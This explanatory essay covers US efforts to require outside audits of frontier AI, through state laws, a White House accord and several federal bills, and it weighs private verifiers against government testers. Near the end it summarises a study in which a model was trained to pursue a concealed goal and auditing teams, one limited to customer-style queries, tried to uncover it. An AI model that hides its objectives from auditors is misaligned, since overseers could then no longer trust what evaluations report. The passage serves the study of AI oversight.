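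## Outside auditors for frontier AI in the United States

No US federal statute requires outside audits of frontier models or gives an agency powers like those of the EU's AI Office. State legislators, the White House and members of Congress have turned to private auditors, whom the developers would usually hire. New York City had already tried this with hiring software, but few employers published an audit.

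### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

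In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Employers the law doesn't cover and employers that are ignoring it both post nothing, so an outsider cannot tell them apart. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply, because publishing the figure could help rejected applicants sue.

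The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

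The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Thirty days of use without an audit could therefore cost $44,000. But if the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss is $2,200, which is probably less than the price of an audit.

New York had outside auditors and the power to fine, but hardly anyone looked for employers that had skipped the audit. Firms can ignore a duty to hire an auditor if nobody checks whether they have done so.

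### What an audit is worth in a California court

In 2025 California legislators replaced the text of SB 813, a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI.

Suppose a developer obtains a favourable assessment of its AI model, the model later starts a fire while running a factory's equipment, and the factory's owner sues. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have given that assessment very different legal effects.

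| Version | Who assesses the model | Effect on the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | A private body that the attorney general has designated | The certificate is a defence to liability, even if the developer was careless |
| Later version, 2025 | The same | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the owner has to prove otherwise |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An auditor, which may be a designated IVO | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

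Under the enacted law, a jury can hear about the audit and decide how much weight to give it. Learned Hand treated the customs of the tugboat trade similarly, as evidence of care that a court could find insufficient. The audit could hurt the developer's defense if the auditor had warned about the fault that caused the fire.

The earlier versions would have created far more demand for certificates. A developer that expected to lose $20 million a year in lawsuits would pay $1 million for a certificate that defeated them. But it would also want the certifier most likely to approve it, and injured people would lose their cases because of that choice. The final text avoids this danger but gives developers much less reason to hire a certifier.

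Under the law, no company has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency then has another year to decide how an auditor can become an IVO.

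The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the companies it would assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This rule prevents the most obvious kind of influence, but the developer still chooses which IVO to hire.

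Legislators also narrowed what an audit has to cover. An earlier version defined an audit as an assessment of whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The enacted definition covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore approve a company's procedures without testing how its model behaves, as can happen with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Each IVO must send the state an annual report on its methods and funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about any company.

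### Why California has no audit duty

*SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis from July, lists several other California bills that would have required AI audits. Legislators removed the audit requirements from SB 53 and from bills on health software and companion chatbots. The governor vetoed another bill, on children's use of chatbots, an earlier draft of which had required audits. At the time of the analysis, California had no law requiring independent AI audits.

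In a letter about a related bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, follow clear standards and face consequences for misconduct.

These demands are reasonable, but they can delay an audit duty indefinitely. Companies resist the duty because there are too few qualified auditors, and few people will train as auditors while no company has to hire one. SB 813 is partly an attempt to solve this problem by creating the credential first. It might work if insurers, buyers or other states then start to ask for an IVO's report.

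Under a June 2026 version of SB 813, a seven-member state commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The Chamber objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that standards bodies bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees. The final law has no commission or state safety standard. The agency will consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

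California legislators returned to the subject in December 2026. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a group of bills that includes independent oversight of frontier developers. One of them would place safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

### Illinois goes further than New York

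New York State's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they do not have to hire an auditor.

Illinois's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 315, in May 2026. It applies to large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires each to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the governor signalled that he would sign it. By July, a congressional summary listed it among existing state statutes.

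The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the work. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any significant departures, and assess how much authority the responsible managers have. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, which gives one identifiable person a reason to be careful. State officials can read the report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary.

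These rules are much more specific than California's, but the developer still writes its own framework, so an honest auditor may have to pass a company that promised little. The Illinois audit should be more useful for catching a company that makes a precise promise and breaks it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) met President Trump and agreed to safety commitments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

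In the accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside evaluation and a review by an independent committee of the board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

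The accord had no deadlines at first. According to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October. It met the companies on 3 December and agreed the following dates, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
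- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts in early January could read the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, but the standard for the new controls might not be finished. The company could then write that standard with the auditor's help, which might improve the text but would make it harder for the auditor to criticise it later.

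The dates settle when the companies will hire auditors but leave most of the other terms open.

- Nobody has set common criteria for the audits. One company could ask its auditor to test the model, and another could ask for a review of its paperwork.
- Nobody has defined who is qualified, as Desai complained. An evaluation laboratory, an accounting firm and a consultant with one employee could all count as an external auditor.
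- There is no date by which the auditors must finish and no duty to publish what they find.
- There is no stated penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring a bad report.

Two companies could both keep their promise even if one commissioned a year of deep testing and the other a two-week review. The public would have difficulty telling which company had commissioned which.

The accord may still change what some companies do. Because six rivals made the same promise at the same time, none has to worry about paying for an audit while its competitors save the money. A company that failed to name an auditor by New Year would also attract attention. That pressure works well for getting companies to hire an auditor, which journalists can easily check, but less well for the quality of the audit, which journalists cannot see.

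### Two different audits in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led a House bill that would have answered many of the accord's open questions. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations into three groups.

| Group | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
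|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish reports on new models and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

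The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, as in Illinois, while the IVO assesses whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. A very large developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

To judge what is good enough, the IVO compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $100 billion, and the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 trillion. The model fails if the chance of that disaster is above 1 in 100, because the expected loss is then larger than the benefits. At 1 in 50, for example, the expected loss is $200 billion. At 1 in 1,000, it is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefits, and the model passes.

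No test can currently distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 50 chance. Two competent IVOs could study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and a company would have good reason to seek out the more optimistic one. Benefits are also easier to estimate generously than risks, because the developer has sales forecasts but no record of past disasters.

The bill's rules on access and reporting are stronger. The IVO can see unredacted records, systems and staff, and must describe any important limit on its access. It must report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the report first. By contrast, METR's exercise with four AI companies depended on their voluntary cooperation.

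An IVO would also risk losing its licence by being too lenient. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem, had recommended an adequate remedy and was not itself at fault. This rule gives an IVO some of the motives of a boiler insurer. It could also encourage an IVO to list every conceivable weakness so that it can later point to a warning. Officials might then struggle to find the serious faults among the trivial ones.

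Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, which is far more than SB 53's maximum fine and about a fifth of the annual revenue of a company that only just qualified as very large.

Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what would happen in an emergency.

1. The IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
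2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that stops or restricts the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
5. Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation is a crime.

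These steps connect someone who can find the danger to someone who can act on it. Boeing employees who had doubts about MCAS had no such duty to report those doubts outside the company.

The July bill also had weaknesses. Each developer would choose and pay its IVO. The bill required conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report from Congress's auditors on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry, but the report could identify a loss of independence only after it had happened. The duty to retain an IVO would begin up to a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client, so a shortage of qualified applicants could postpone it indefinitely. The bill would also have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers, a clause aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

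### Three bills, three ways to block a model

By early December Congress had three main proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act and then published a discussion draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The table draws on the July text and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the three newer proposals.

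| Bill | Who sets the standards | Who tests | Who licenses or oversees the testers | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | Developers write frameworks; Commerce sets minimum requirements for them | Licensed IVOs | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER, revised | No binding federal safety standards | IVOs | A new regulator in Commerce | The federal government |
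| MONITOR | A new regulator in Commerce decides how to evaluate models | IVOs | The same regulator | The federal government, by refusing approval before release |
| SAFE | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | No licence needed, because the testers work for the government | The Commerce Secretary |

None of the three newer bills overrides stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue alongside a federal one. This is a large change from the July version.

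Under the MONITOR Act, a model would need approval before release, as an airliner does. To issue an emergency order, the government has to notice the danger and justify its decision while people may already be using the model. Advance approval is safer if officials can judge a model reasonably well, but otherwise it may block useful models and still let dangerous ones through.

Advance approval also does little about a model that causes harm inside the company before release. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a developer uses a model internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI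 research.

Of the three, only SAFE has support from both parties, though it has just one Republican backer. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. A developer might replace its best model several times before the first government evaluator arrived.

### The case for competing verifiers

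The idea behind IVOs owes a lot to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposed dividing the work of regulation between governments and private regulators.

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it.
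3. Every company in the industry has to buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one.
4. The private regulators compete to achieve the outcome more cheaply or with less disruption.
5. The government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

SB 813 adopted only part of this design. California will recognise expert verifiers, but it sets no outcome for them to achieve, and companies do not have to hire one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was much closer to the design, since it set a required outcome, made companies hire a verifier and let the government revoke licences.

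Supporters argue that governments cannot hire enough people who understand frontier models, because AI companies pay far more. A private verifier can match those salaries and pass the cost to its clients. It can also change a test as soon as researchers find a flaw, while an agency may have to consult the public and rewrite a regulation. If one verifier develops a better method, the others have to improve or lose business.

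Some AI developers also want outside testing to be compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the United States should regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft, and block those that fail the tests. But he proposed that a qualified third party do the testing, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

### The case for government testing

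In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. They argued that, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, companies should not write their own rules. Their proposal leaves room for private auditors, since the government could write the standard and let others check compliance. SAFE goes further by having government employees check compliance.

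Government testers do not need repeat business. They can also use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that an agency would hesitate to share with a private firm, and they can take a bad result directly to the official who can block the model.

The argument about expertise is also weaker than it appears. To license an IVO under the July bill, officials would have to decide whether its methods were adequate and whether new technology had made them obsolete. A government that knows too little to test a model will find it hard to judge someone else's tests. UKAS had this difficulty with the certifier of Grenfell Tower's cladding. Officials would need fewer experts to supervise IVOs than to do all the testing themselves, but they would still need some very good ones.

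Private verification might not be faster to introduce either. The July bill gave the government 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers up to a year after the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. Even with no delay between those steps, the duty to retain one might not apply for about 18 months, the same wait as for most of SAFE. A private system would be faster later, when verifiers had to update their tests.

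Companies can capture both government and private testers. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, and a single agency that approves every model would be an obvious target for lobbying and political pressure. A developer could not easily influence all of several private verifiers, but it would need to influence only one if it could choose which one checks its models.

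### A race to leniency with six customers

Competition improves a product when the customer wants it to be good. A developer may want a thorough assessment because its managers want to know if a model is dangerous. But a developer about to release a product may prefer a verifier that finds nothing. Competition seems to have made New York's garages more lenient for a similar reason.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government revoke the licence of any verifier with poor results. This can work for frequent harms, such as dangerous medical advice from chatbots, which a regulator could count the way port inspectors count detained ships. Catastrophes are too rare to judge verifiers by. A lenient verifier might collect fees for ten years before a disaster exposed it, and a careful one might have a disaster in its first year through bad luck.

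A regulator could instead give verifiers a model with a known fault and see who finds it. In a similar test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. Such tests would show whether verifiers had the skill to find a fault, but not whether they would report one to a client they were afraid of losing.

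That fear could be strong because there are so few clients. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, each verifier would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income. An audit firm in Gujarat could survive the loss of one textile mill much more easily. SB 813 and the July bill's annual audit both ban fees that depend on the result, but such a ban does not address the risk of losing a client.

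The remedies from Gujarat would help more. The government could assign a verifier to each developer for several years, collect a fixed fee from the whole industry and have its own staff repeat a sample of the tests. Anthropic's policy proposals, which the Californian committee quotes, include pooled or public funding for evaluators. The proposals would also leave evaluators generally free to publish criticism of a developer, as long as they protect confidential information.

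Assigning verifiers to developers would remove most of the competition Hadfield and Clark hoped for, since verifiers would no longer have to win clients. They could still compete for the government's assignments on the quality of their work, which is better than competing for developers' approval. This system would need a smaller government staff than SAFE and give developers less influence over their verifiers than the July FRONTIER Act. Public officials should keep the power to block a model, because a private firm that stopped a release could face a ruinous lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies.
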